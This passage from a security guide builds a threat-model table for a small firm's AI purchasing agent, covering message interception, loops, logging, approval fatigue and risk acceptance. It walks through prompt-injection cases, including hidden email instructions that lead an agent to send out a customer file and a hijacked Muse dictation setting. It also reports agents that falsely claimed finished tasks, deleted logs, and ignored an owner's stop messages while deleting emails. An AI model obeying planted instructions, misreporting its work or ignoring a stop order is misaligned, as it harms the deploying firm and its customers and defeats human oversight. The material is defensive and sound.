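| Test | Every quarter, 30 emails with a harmless planted instruction, 10 of which act only through a saved note | Every month, compare installed versions with the list, and check the recipients of a test email at the mail service | Every quarter, 20 signed test messages with wrong quantities, prices or extra text |

A stolen account stays in R3, which already covers how to lock the thief out.

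The figures are guesses, as in the other rows. For R4a, the firm assumes 1.5 of the two successful attacks a year need an action outside the agent's new limits and cost $7,000 each, while the other 0.5 use only actions within those limits and cost $3,000 each. It expects the mitigations to stop 14 in 15 of the first group but only one in five of the second. That leaves 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 attacks a year, and the expected loss falls from $12,000 to $1,900.

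Attacks that stay within the agent's permissions account for $1,200 of that $1,900. Tighter rules on tools would hardly reduce this part. The purchasing manager could reduce it by comparing a few of the agent's recommendations with the original quotes each month.

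## Interception and alteration of messages in transit

Row R5 covers the **man-in-the-middle attack**, in which someone between two genuine, uncompromised parties reads, alters, replays or replaces their messages.

According to RFC 3552, a 2003 guide for people who write internet standards, such an attacker is usually assumed to have almost complete control of the network but not of the computers at either end. The attacker can read any message, and can remove, change or forge messages without being detected. The guide excludes the computers at the ends because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one of them.

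Suppose the purchasing agent orders 100 oak boards. An attacker on the network could interfere in five ways.

| What the attacker does | Consequence for the order |
|---|---|
| Reads it | A rival furniture maker learns what the firm pays per board |
| Alters it | The supplier receives an order for 900 boards |
| Replays it | The supplier receives the order twice and delivers 200 boards |
| Drops it | No timber arrives, and the workshop has nothing to cut |
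| Impersonates the supplier | The attacker confirms the order and sends an invoice with their own bank details |

Encryption alone prevents an attacker from reading messages, but not from altering or dropping them. With some kinds of encryption, an attacker can change a chosen character without being able to read the message. Computers usually store "1" and "9" as codes that differ in a single bit, so an attacker who knows where the quantity is in the message can flip that bit and turn 100 into 900. No encryption prevents an attacker who controls the cable from cutting it, and the sender can only notice that no confirmation has arrived.

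### What TLS does

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that secures connections to web addresses starting with "https". When the gateway connects to the timber supplier's server using the current version, TLS 1.3, the two computers take these steps.

1. **They agree on a key.** Each computer makes up a temporary secret and sends the other a public value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the value it received, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper sees both public values but cannot feasibly work out the key from them.
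2. **The gateway checks the server's certificate.** A certificate is a signed statement by a certificate authority, a company that vouches for websites, that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain. The gateway checks that it trusts the authority, that the certificate is still valid and that the domain is the one it wanted.
3. **The server proves that the certificate is its own.** Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also signs a record of the conversation so far with the matching private key.
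4. **They encrypt and protect the messages.** Each piece of data carries a tag that only someone with the shared key can calculate. If anyone changes the data, the tag no longer matches and the connection closes. The computers also count the pieces, so a repeated or missing one causes the same failure.

Without the second and third steps, the gateway could agree on one key with an attacker, who would agree on another with the supplier and pass messages between the gateway and the supplier. Both connections would be encrypted, but the attacker could read everything. Programmers sometimes switch off certificate checks during testing to silence an error. If they forget to switch them back on, the mistake may go unnoticed because orders still go through.

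TLS 1.3 also has an option to save time by sending data before a resumed connection is fully set up. An attacker can replay this early data, so the gateway should not use the option for orders.

### Mutual TLS and the end of the hop

In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. With mutual TLS, which R3 introduced to protect tokens, the client also proves its identity with a certificate. The timber supplier's server can then refuse a stranger's connection before reading any orders. The two firms can also accept only the certificates they have given each other, so a false certificate from a public authority would not work on this link.

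Mutual TLS identifies the connecting computer but does not establish whether that computer may place a particular order. ASD's ACSC warns about systems that check permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. The supplier should therefore check every order, even on an authenticated connection.

TLS protects data only between the computer that encrypts it and the one that decrypts it. Large services often decrypt at a proxy, a program that receives requests and forwards them to the right machine. That machine then has to rely on what the proxy passes on.

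Meta had a flaw of this kind in Muse, its personal AI agent, about four months before the launch. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, a login check trusted a header (a line of information attached to a web request) that a local proxy added. Meta then moved the system and introduced a second proxy layer, after which outside requests could also carry the trusted header, even if the encryption on each hop was faultless. A researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on Meta employees' test machines. Meta shut down the service, fixed the flaw and stopped trusting local requests. It has not disclosed how many machines were exposed.

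### Who can read an email and a chat message

An order by email and an instruction in the team chat both make several hops.

| Message | Where it passes | Can anyone there read the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Order by email, from the agent to Hartley Timber | The firm's model provider | Yes, because its model writes the email |
| | The firm's gateway | Yes |
| | The firm's mail company | Yes, and it keeps a copy |
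| | The networks between the two mail companies | Only if the mail servers fail to use TLS or to check certificates |
| | Hartley's mail company and any outside spam filter | Yes |
| | Hartley's staff, or its agent and that agent's model provider | Yes |
| Instruction by chat, from the purchasing manager to the agent | The manager's phone | Yes |
| | The networks to and from the chat company | No, if TLS works |
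| | The chat company | Yes, on most workplace services |
| | The firm's gateway | Yes |
| | The firm's model provider | Yes |

Email is vulnerable between the mail companies because many mail servers, by default, encrypt only if the receiving server offers to. An attacker between the servers can delete that offer so that the email travels in plain text. A standard called MTA-STS prevents this by letting a domain's owner publish a policy requiring other servers to use TLS with a valid certificate when they deliver its mail. The furniture maker can protect incoming quotes by publishing a policy for its own domain. Its outgoing orders are protected only if Hartley publishes a policy and the furniture maker's mail company obeys it.

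End-to-end encryption would keep the text from the mail and chat companies, because only the two ends could decrypt it. The agent's end is the gateway, which must decrypt the message and pass it to the model provider, so the provider would still see the firm's prices. The firm could avoid this by running a model on its own computer, but someone at the twelve-person firm would have to maintain it.

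A provider's promise not to look at a customer's data is weaker protection than a system that prevents it from looking. Meta's policies forbid it to look inside the virtual machines where Muse runs, but SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, admitted that it technically could. Meta plans a version in which users manage the keys and Meta has no access. Until a provider offers something similar for the purchasing agent, the firm depends on its contract with the provider.

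### Signing the order itself

A signature on the message survives all these hops. The sender's software calculates a short fingerprint of the order and signs it with a private key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the order was changed on the way. The DKIM signatures in R2 work similarly, but the mail company usually adds them, so they do not reveal changes made before the email reached that company.

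The furniture maker's credential broker should sign each order after it passes the policy check. A signature cannot reveal errors or tampering that happened before signing. If someone at the model provider changed 100 boards to 900, the broker would sign an order for 900 unless the policy check compared the quantity with the one the manager approved.

The two firms also have to agree on the exact form of the signed text. If a program along the route rewrites "100" as "100.0", the signature check fails even though the meaning is the same.

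A signature does not stop replay, because an exact copy of a signed order has a valid signature. The signed text must therefore also include a unique message number, the time of sending and the intended recipient. Suppose the firm sends the timber supplier an order for 100 boards at 10:00, with message number 5821. The supplier accepts an order only if the signature is valid, the order names the supplier as recipient, it was sent no more than five minutes ago and the message number is new. The genuine order arrives a second later and passes. If an attacker has captured a copy and resends it to the supplier, the supplier rejects it because message number 5821 has already been used.

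| What the attacker tries | Signature | Recipient | Time | Message number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the copy again at 10:02 | Valid | Correct | Recent | **Already used** |
| Sends the copy again at 10:30 | Valid | Correct | **Too old** | Perhaps deleted from the record |
| Sends the copy to another timber yard at 10:02 | Valid | **Wrong** | Recent | New to that yard |
| Changes the number to 5822 and sends it at 10:02 | **Invalid** | Correct | Recent | New |

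The message number catches the simple replay at 10:02. With the time limit, the supplier does not have to keep every number for ever. If the supplier also accepts times up to one minute in the future, in case the two clocks differ, it has to keep each number for at least six minutes.

The record of numbers is easy to get wrong. If the supplier keeps it only in memory and the server restarts at 10:01, the copy sent at 10:02 will look new. Two servers that split the work need a shared record, or the attacker can send the copy to the server that did not receive the original. The software must also check and save the number in a single step, otherwise two copies that arrive at the same moment could both pass.

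These checks also help prevent duplicate orders when a message has to be resent. If the confirmation gets lost, the gateway should send the identical message again, so that the supplier recognises number 5821 and repeats its confirmation without creating a second order. If the agent writes a new message, with a new number and a new time, every check passes and 200 boards arrive. The supplier should also refuse a second message for the same purchase order unless the firm has marked it as a change.

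Confirmations must carry the same signature and three entries. If none arrives within ten minutes, the gateway alerts the purchasing manager, who can follow up by phone. No other measure would handle dropped messages much better.

### What the two agent protocols require

The firms could build their link on an existing protocol such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A), but a product can follow either specification and still leave out much of this protection.

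| Protection | MCP | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Required for the servers that issue access tokens, where an implementation uses MCP's authorization rules | Required in production |
| Authentication of the caller | Optional | Required on every request if the agent's description asks for it; the agent's developer chooses the method |
| Signed description of the agent or tool | Not required | Optional |
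| Signature on each message | Not required | Not required |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional, and the protocol's 2026 draft keeps that wording. Implementations that support authorization over the web "should" follow the specification, which in internet standards allows exceptions for a good reason. A tool that runs on the same computer as the agent and exchanges text with it directly should instead take its credentials from the computer's environment, where R3 showed an agent can easily read them.

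The Model Context Protocol (MCP) revision of 28 July 2026 brought what the MCP blog calls "authorization hardening", but the bigger change, according to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, is in how programs communicate. MCP no longer has sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so there is no session ID for an attacker to steal. A server that needs to remember something between requests now gives the client a handle, which the client returns as an ordinary tool argument. The model usually fills in these arguments, so the handle passes through its context and may end up in logs. A server should never accept a handle as proof of who is calling.

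A2A describes each agent in an "Agent Card", which lists its address, its abilities and how to authenticate to it. The specification lets developers sign the card and recommends that clients check the signature. Checking helps against one of the threats on OWASP's list, a fake agent with a copied descriptor, because changing the address on a signed card makes the signature invalid. An attacker can still sign a new card with their own key, so the client has to know in advance whose key to expect, as the furniture maker does because it already has the timber supplier's key.

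Neither protocol signs individual orders, so the two firms have to add the signature, the message number, the time and the recipient themselves.

### Interception on the user's own Mac

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026 and released a Mac version with access to local files and messages on 17 September. On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle published an attack that demonstrated interception before any message reached the network.

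The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) gives Wardle's account. The Muse Mac app had an undocumented setting that controlled where it sent the user's dictation. Any program running as the logged-in user could change the setting without special permission. Wardle pointed it at a small program on the same Mac. When the user dictated a request, that program could read it and add instructions, which Muse trusted and followed. The program also received the token that signed in to the user's Muse account, which the app sent with the dictation.

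Wardle also used the token beyond the Mac, making Muse on his own iPhone report its location, scan for nearby Bluetooth devices and list the smart-home commands it could send. In his tests, Muse drafted messages but did not send them. He said that macOS still kept other apps from accessing Muse's saved passwords and that the attack did not breach Meta's cloud system.

Wardle published without telling Meta first because he wanted users to know the risk and thought publicity was often the fastest way to get a fix. Meta removed the setting from the released app within a day. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Singleton called the flaw a local privilege escalation, not a remote exploit. Wardle confirmed the fix, but pointed out that a remote attacker could get the necessary local access by tricking a user into pasting in one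 command.

Singleton's description is accurate, and under the assumption in RFC 3552, a network protocol cannot prevent this attack. The attack was still serious because macOS limits what ordinary malware can reach, whereas an attacker who steers Muse can do everything the user has allowed Muse to do. Arntz (2026) similarly argues in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant has a zero-day* that ordinary data-stealing software has to find each password and document itself, while an agent has already gathered the access in one place.

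TLS would not have helped, because it checks that the server matches the address the app was given, not that the address is the right one. Meta could have protected the token with either of two measures from R3, by letting the app send it only to Meta's own addresses or by tying it to a private key that never left the Mac.

The furniture maker's gateway has the same weak point. Many programs that call a language model read the provider's address from a setting. Anyone who changes that setting can receive every email and budget figure that the agent sends to the model, and can send back whatever actions they like. The firm should let only an administrator change the gateway's addresses, and have a program on another computer raise an alarm if an address changes.

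### Completing row R5

The furniture maker requires TLS with certificate checks on every connection it controls and publishes an MTA-STS policy. The timber supplier agrees to use signed orders and confirmations. Other suppliers use ordinary email, so for them the firm relies on the phone call in R2 to catch an invoice with altered bank details.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | R5 |
| Threat | Someone between the firm and the other party reads, alters, replays, drops or replaces messages, and the firm pays into the wrong account or receives the wrong order |
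| Flow and boundary | Every flow between the firm's server and another company |
| Initial risk | 1 every 5 years, about $10,000 each. Worst case: months of messages pass through an attacker's server; about $80,000, perhaps once in 50 years |
| Mitigation | TLS with certificate checks; MTA-STS for incoming email; mutual TLS with agreed certificates on the supplier link; signed orders with a message number, time and recipient; an alert if no confirmation arrives; protected gateway addresses; phone calls about new bank details (R2) |
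| How it works | Prevents and detects |
| What remains | A compromised computer at either end; mail, chat and model companies that can read or change the text; a wrongly issued certificate; visible metadata |
| Residual risk | 1 every 20 years, about $10,000 each. Worst case: about $80,000, perhaps once in 200 years |
| Row owner | Bookkeeper |
| Test | Every quarter, replay a signed test order after 2 minutes and after 30; offer the gateway a certificate for the wrong domain; change the model provider's address on a test copy and see whether the alarm sounds |

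Wrongly issued certificates are rare but have caused harm. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google, and someone then used the certificate to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Certificate authorities now record nearly all new certificates in public logs. The firm can subscribe to a free service that reports any new certificate for its domain, although an attacker may use a false certificate before the report arrives.

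Metadata is information about a message other than its content. TLS hides the text of an order, but someone watching the firm's internet connection can still see which servers it contacts, when, and roughly how much data it sends. A competitor in the same building might work out which timber yard the firm uses. The firm accepts this risk because anyone could learn the same thing by watching the delivery lorries.

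The figures in this row are even less certain than those in the others, because a firm may never find out that someone has read its messages. The firm assumes 0.12 incidents a year on the networks and 0.08 at the endpoints and intermediaries. It expects the measures to stop 11 in 12 of the network incidents but only half of the others, which leaves 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 a year. The expected loss falls from $2,000 to $500 a year. Four in five of the remaining incidents would happen at a computer or company that has to handle the plain text, where stronger network encryption would make no difference.

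## Completing the table and deciding which risks to accept

Rows R6, on message loops and floods, and R7, on missing records, are still empty. Once they are filled in, the furniture maker can compare all its risks and decide which to accept.

### Row R6: loops and floods

In "Agents of Chaos", Shapira and colleagues tried four ways of trapping agents in a loop. When they asked an agent named Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it stopped after about three minutes. When they asked it to write the time in a file and watch that file for changes, it started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. In the longest test, a researcher who owned neither agent told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a job to check for new messages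 indefinitely.

At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents. A loop in one long email thread can cost far more, because the model usually rereads the whole thread before each reply. If every message adds *m* tokens, then *n* replies make the model read

m + 2m + … + nm = mn(n + 1)/2 tokens.

At 200 tokens a message, 100 replies cost about $3 and 1,000 replies about $300. A supplier's automatic "thank you for your message" could start such a loop over a weekend. Many mail systems label automatic replies, and the gateway can refuse to answer those, but another company's agent may not use the label. The firm therefore needs limits that work whoever the sender is.

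- **A rate limit** caps the number of messages in a period, such as five an hour to any one recipient. It slows a loop without ending it, since five an hour for nine days is still 1,080 emails.
- **A turn limit** caps the number of replies before an employee has to look, say eight. Code should count replies per recipient, because a new subject line would reset a count per thread. Background jobs need an end date for the same reason.
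- **A spending cap** stops the agent when it has used the day's budget. It catches loops that the other limits miss, but an attacker can use up the budget with junk email and leave real quotes waiting. Separate budgets for strangers and known suppliers prevent this.

The firm also caps the total value of orders per day, because duplicate timber orders cost more than the extra tokens. Shapira and colleagues put a mail server out of action by flooding it with only about ten emails, each with an attachment of roughly 10 MB, and the agent did not warn its owner. The gateway should therefore reject large attachments from strangers.

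### Row R7: what the log must hold

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, lists the minimum a log should contain. A log that meets this minimum for one order could look like this.

| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work | Purchasing manager's chat account, 09:12 |
| Which agent and task | Purchasing agent, order 1182 |
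| What the agent had read | Quotes 311 and 314, by reference number |
| Which rules applied | Version 14 of the policy file |
| What the model proposed | 400 boards at £18, to the supplier on order 1182 |
| What code and people decided | Recipient check passed; manager approved at 09:20 |
| What left the gateway | Final recipients, message number, time, fingerprint of the text |
| What happened next | Signed confirmation for 400 boards at 09:31 |

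The log must record both the proposed message and the final one to reveal when a tool like postmark-mcp adds a recipient in between. It must also show whether each attempt was blocked or completed. OpenAI advises keeping sensitive content to a minimum, so the firm logs reference numbers and fingerprints and leaves the emails in an archive that the agent cannot delete from.

The gateway and the credential broker write these entries because an agent's own account is unreliable. In several cases that Shapira and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

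The agent must not be able to edit the log either. ASD's ACSC describes an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

Microsoft's toolkit adds a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 51. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every later fingerprint or cut off the end. The firm therefore emails the latest fingerprint to its accountant each evening, so that a copy is outside the intruder's reach.

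| Column | R6: loop or flood | R7: missing records |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Automatic systems keep answering each other, software resends a message, or someone sends thousands; the firm gets duplicate orders, a large bill or delays | The log is incomplete, or someone alters it, and the firm cannot prove what it ordered or find out what went wrong |
| Flow and boundary | Any channel, in either direction | Every flow |
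| Initial risk | 4 a year, about $1,500 each. Worst case: a weekend of duplicate orders; about $40,000, perhaps once in 20 years | 2 a year, about $2,000 each. Worst case: an intruder erases the evidence of a break-in; about $30,000, perhaps once in 25 years |
| Mitigation | Rate, turn and spending limits; a daily cap on orders; end dates for background jobs; a size limit on attachments | The gateway and broker write the log; the agent cannot edit it; a hash chain with a daily copy outside the firm |
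| How it works | Prevents and limits | Detects and limits |
| What remains | Slow loops that stay under every limit; a flood that blocks new suppliers | Conversations by phone; actions in tools that keep no log |
| Residual risk | 1 a year, about $500. Worst case: about $10,000, perhaps once in 50 years | 1 every 4 years, about $1,600 each. Worst case: about $30,000, perhaps once in 150 years |
| Row owner | Purchasing manager | Bookkeeper |
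| Test | Every quarter, connect the agent to a mailbox that answers everything | Every quarter, reconstruct five orders from the log alone, and try to edit an entry from the agent's account |

### The condensed table

The decision column uses four terms: reduce (apply a mitigation), avoid (give up the activity that causes the risk), transfer (make someone else bear the cost) and accept (live with the risk). The firm has reduced every risk below, so the column shows what it does about the risk that remains.

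| Row | Initial risk | Main mitigation | Residual risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Misdirected message | 5 a year, $4,000 each | Code chooses the address | 1 a year, $4,000 (medium) | Accept for 6 months; avoid the worst case by never emailing comparisons |
| R2 Impersonated sender | 3 a year, $8,000 each | Sender checks, access limits, phone calls | 1 every 2 years, $6,500 (medium) | Transfer large losses; accept the rest for 6 months |
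| R3 Leaked credential | 1 every 2 years, $10,000 each | Credential broker | 1 every 10 years, $9,000 (medium) | Accept for 3 months |
| R4a Hostile inputs | 2 a year, $6,000 each | Limits on recipients and orders | 1 every 2 years, $3,800 (medium) | Accept for 6 months |
| R4b Hostile software | 1 every 10 years, $20,000 each | Allow-list and pinned versions | 1 every 40 years, $12,500 (low) | Accept for a year |
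| R4c Supplier's agent | 1 every 5 years, $10,000 each | Fixed format, cap on open orders | 1 every 10 years, $5,000 (medium) | Accept for 6 months |
| R5 Interception | 1 every 5 years, $10,000 each | TLS and signed orders | 1 every 20 years, $10,000 (low) | Accept for a year |
| R6 Loop or flood | 4 a year, $1,500 each | Rate, turn and spending limits | 1 a year, $500 (low) | Accept for a year |
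| R7 Missing records | 2 a year, $2,000 each | A log the agent cannot edit | 1 every 4 years, $1,600 (medium) | Accept for 6 months |

The expected losses add up to $77,000 a year before the mitigations and about $12,300 after them. Expected losses can be added even when the threats are connected, as long as no incident is counted in two rows. But every residual figure assumes that the mitigations are working, and several rows depend on the same mitigations.

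### Mitigations that several rows share

| Shared mitigation | Rows | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check in the gateway | R1, R2, R4a, R6 | The agent can write to anyone, as often as it likes |
| Credential broker | R3, R4b, R5, R7 | An intruder can sign orders and add false log entries |
| Supplier directory | R1, R2, R4a, R5 | A false entry receives orders and passes as a known sender |
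| Employees' approval and phone calls | R1, R2, R4a, R5 | Large payments and offers to strangers go through |

If an update switched off the policy check and nobody noticed for three months, the four rows that depend on it could return to their initial risk. Their combined expected loss is $62,000 a year without mitigations and $9,650 with them, so the extra loss over those three months would be about $13,000, more than a year's residual risk for the whole table. That is an upper limit, because employees would still phone suppliers about new bank details. Even so, the gateway should send nothing when it cannot load its rules. Microsoft's toolkit has a strict mode that works this way, which Microsoft recommends for live systems.

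### From a hidden instruction to a customer file

An attacker can also combine the gaps that several rows leave open. Suppose the firm gives the agent the new job of booking deliveries of finished furniture. Hauliers need customers' addresses, so the firm lets every approved haulier receive data from its file of 3,000 customers.

1. An attacker sets up "Brookside Haulage" with its own domain. Its email passes DMARC, its rates are good, and an employee approves it as a new haulier (R2).
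2. Its next email contains a hidden instruction to send the complete delivery list (R4a).
3. The agent copies the whole customer file into "deliveries.csv". Approved hauliers may read that file, so the attachment check passes (R1).
4. An employee gets a request to approve sending "deliveries.csv" to Brookside Haulage, and approves it.

OWASP warns that agents can chain tools in ways that bypass the restrictions on each one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a cumulative authorization failure, because the last action looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file it uses came from.

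R1, R2 and R4a each have a medium residual risk. Rating the chain requires estimating how often all the steps happen together. R4a leaves one successful attack every two years, or 0.5 a year. If the steps were unrelated, perhaps one attack in 20 would come from an approved haulier, and a careful employee might miss one bad request in five. That would give 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.005 leaks a year, or one every 200 years.

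But the attacker sets up the haulier in order to send the instruction. If 40% of attackers do this and employees approve 55% of the requests, there are 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.11 leaks a year, or about one every nine years. Each leak is assumed to cost $120,000 in legal advice, letters to customers and lost business. The harm is therefore high and the likelihood medium, which is a high risk in the firm's matrix. The expected loss is $13,200 a year, more than for all the rows in the table combined.

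For this reason, OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent's abilities in combination, such as access to sensitive data together with the ability to send information to outsiders. The furniture maker can easily break the chain at the third step by replacing the agent's access to the customer file with a tool that returns one address for one booked delivery.

### What an approver needs to see

The 55% in that calculation comes from an experiment in which Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

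| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

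Most of the improvement came from showing people the facts. The further gain from stating the combined effect could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Stating the combined effect also made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens.

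For the Brookside email, a good request would read: "This file contains the names and addresses of 3,000 customers. Brookside Haulage has one delivery booked. Your rule is that hauliers receive only the addresses for their own deliveries." Code has to write the request from its own records, because a steered agent would describe the file as a delivery list.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the screen block actions by itself. In 120 runs with an attack, the block reduced the number of unsafe actions carried out from 52 to 6 for one small model and from 58 to 7 for another. With the block, each model also completed four fewer of 120 harmless runs. Code should therefore block the unsafe actions it can recognise and leave people to decide the cases where it lacks enough evidence.

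### How volume wears attention down

Even a good screen fails if people stop reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

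Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with that check, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Both are reasons to expect somewhat more careful review from a purchasing manager spending the firm's money. Other evidence is consistent with the figures, though. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents that damaged files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request did not show what the command would do.

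Standing rules do not solve the problem if they only postpone the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in a session of about 11 minutes. People who had to approve every action let through 40.3% of those that went beyond the task. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about excessive actions, they approved 66.8% of them. The comparison is imperfect, because Yan added people to the second group after the random assignment, and some of the "excessive" actions were helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But more than a third of the people who had to approve every action let the assistant read private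 messages that the task did not require.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that the design of current agents makes oversight less reliable. In the table, an approval step should therefore lower a residual risk rating by about half at most, unless the firm has measured how reliable its own approvers are.

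The furniture maker can protect its approvers' attention by asking them less often. ASD's ACSC advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval, based on each action's impact, likelihood and reversibility. Approving all 10,000 of the agent's messages a year would mean about 40 requests every working day. The firm asks only about first-time recipients (30 a year), new bank details (15), large orders (about 50) and offers in a negotiation (about 200), which comes to about six requests a week.

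It could cut the last group further by having the manager approve a plan, such as "negotiate with Hartley Timber, up to £19 a board", which code then enforces. People seem to read plans more critically. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests.

### The inbox that forgot to ask

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But on her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

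According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), the real inbox was too big for the model's context. The software made room by compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter version, and her instruction was lost. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm she sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the program.

Yue had also deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and thought she might have missed one, so compaction may not be the only cause. The remedy is the same either way, because her instruction was text in the model's context and worked only while it stayed there and the model followed it. The agent later saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get approval first, but that rule is also only text.

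A policy check does not depend on the model's memory. At the furniture maker, the tool that sends an order will not run without an approval record, which code creates when the manager clicks "approve". The record covers one recipient, one text and one set of attachments. If the agent changes any of them, the record no longer matches and the tool will not send the order.

The same incident shows that the stop button has to be outside the conversation. OpenAI notes that stopping a task may leave its access tokens valid, and that revoking a token does not stop work already under way. The furniture maker's button, which every employee can press from a phone, therefore ends the program and makes the broker refuse all further requests.

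### Who may accept a risk, and for how long

The four decisions usually work in combination, as rows R1 and R2 show.

**Reduce** is the usual choice, and the firm stops adding measures when the next one would cost more than it saves. **Avoid** suits harms that the firm might not survive, such as a leak of the full comparison of quotes (R1), so the firm bars any session that can open the comparison from sending email.

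**Transfer** usually means insurance. In R2, a payment of $60,000 to an impostor might happen once in 50 years. With a $5,000 excess, insurance would pay out an average of $1,100 a year, which is less than a premium of $1,500. The premium may still be worth paying, because a firm of twelve can find $1,500 every year more easily than $60,000 at once. The policy must cover payments that the firm's own software makes, and the bookkeeper should get this confirmed in writing. Insurance transfers only the cost, since, as OpenAI notes, whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does.

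Each risk marked **Accept** needs a name, a reason and an end date. ASD's ACSC wants organisations to define who owns each risk. At the furniture maker, a row owner may accept a risk whose worst-case loss is below $20,000, and only the managing director may accept a larger one. The contractor who installed the agent may not accept any. The firm also should not treat risks to its customers' privacy as its own to accept, which is another reason to remove the agent's access to the customer file.

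The end date matters because the reasons for accepting a risk go out of date. The entry for R3 reads: "Accepted by the managing director for three months. The chat service offers only permanent tokens. Ends early if it offers expiring ones, or if the agent gets access to another channel." OpenAI similarly recommends a new review whenever an agent gains tools, data, autonomy or a new place to run. By that rule, the plan to add the delivery job should have prompted a new review of R1, R2 and R4a before the job started.

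### Low-risk tasks only, or wider use?

Six national cyber agencies, including ASD's ACSC, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Under this advice, the furniture maker would accept much less risk. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May.

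OpenAI's guide, published in August, is for companies that want to use agents across the business, including for work that involves payments and customer records. Under the guide, companies should consider what harm an agent could still do with its controls in place, and the most serious action it could complete before someone else has to decide. The guide sets no limit on the kind of task. As a company gains evidence that its limits on an agent work, it can expand what the agent may do.

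Both sides have a bias. OpenAI sells agents, while security agencies are held responsible for break-ins but not for the hours a purchasing manager spends copying prices. The agencies also write for critical infrastructure and defence, where a mistake can do far more harm than a wrong delivery of oak. OpenAI and the agencies largely agree on practical measures, and both want narrow access, independent approval of serious actions and a gradual start.

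Under the agencies' rule, the purchasing agent does not qualify, because it reads the budget and places orders. A smaller version probably would qualify if it used templates to ask suppliers for quotes and delivery dates, and could not read the budget or place orders. The furniture maker should start with this version, because nearly every figure in its table is still a guess. It can then give the agent one power at a time, beginning with small orders to the timber supplier, where the fixed format and the $15,000 cap on open orders already limit what a mistake could cost.

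## Testing the mitigations and keeping the table current

Tests can replace some of the guesses in the furniture maker's table with measurements, and sometimes they reveal that a mitigation never worked.

### A pass condition for every row

Each row already describes a trial, but it also needs a pass condition. The firm writes this down before the trial so that nobody can decide afterwards that a bad result was good enough.

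| Row | Trial | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 100 drafts with a planted error | The gateway holds every draft to an unlisted address, and at most 20 of the 100 errors get through |
| R2 | 20 false requests | No data leaves, and no order or payment goes ahead |
| R3 | Revoke a mailbox token | The broker stops using it at once, and the mail service refuses it within 15 minutes |
| R4a | 30 emails with a harmless planted instruction | No message goes to anyone outside the session's limits |
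| R4b | A test email through each third-party tool | The mail service shows exactly one recipient |
| R4c | 20 signed messages with wrong details | Code holds or rejects all 20 |
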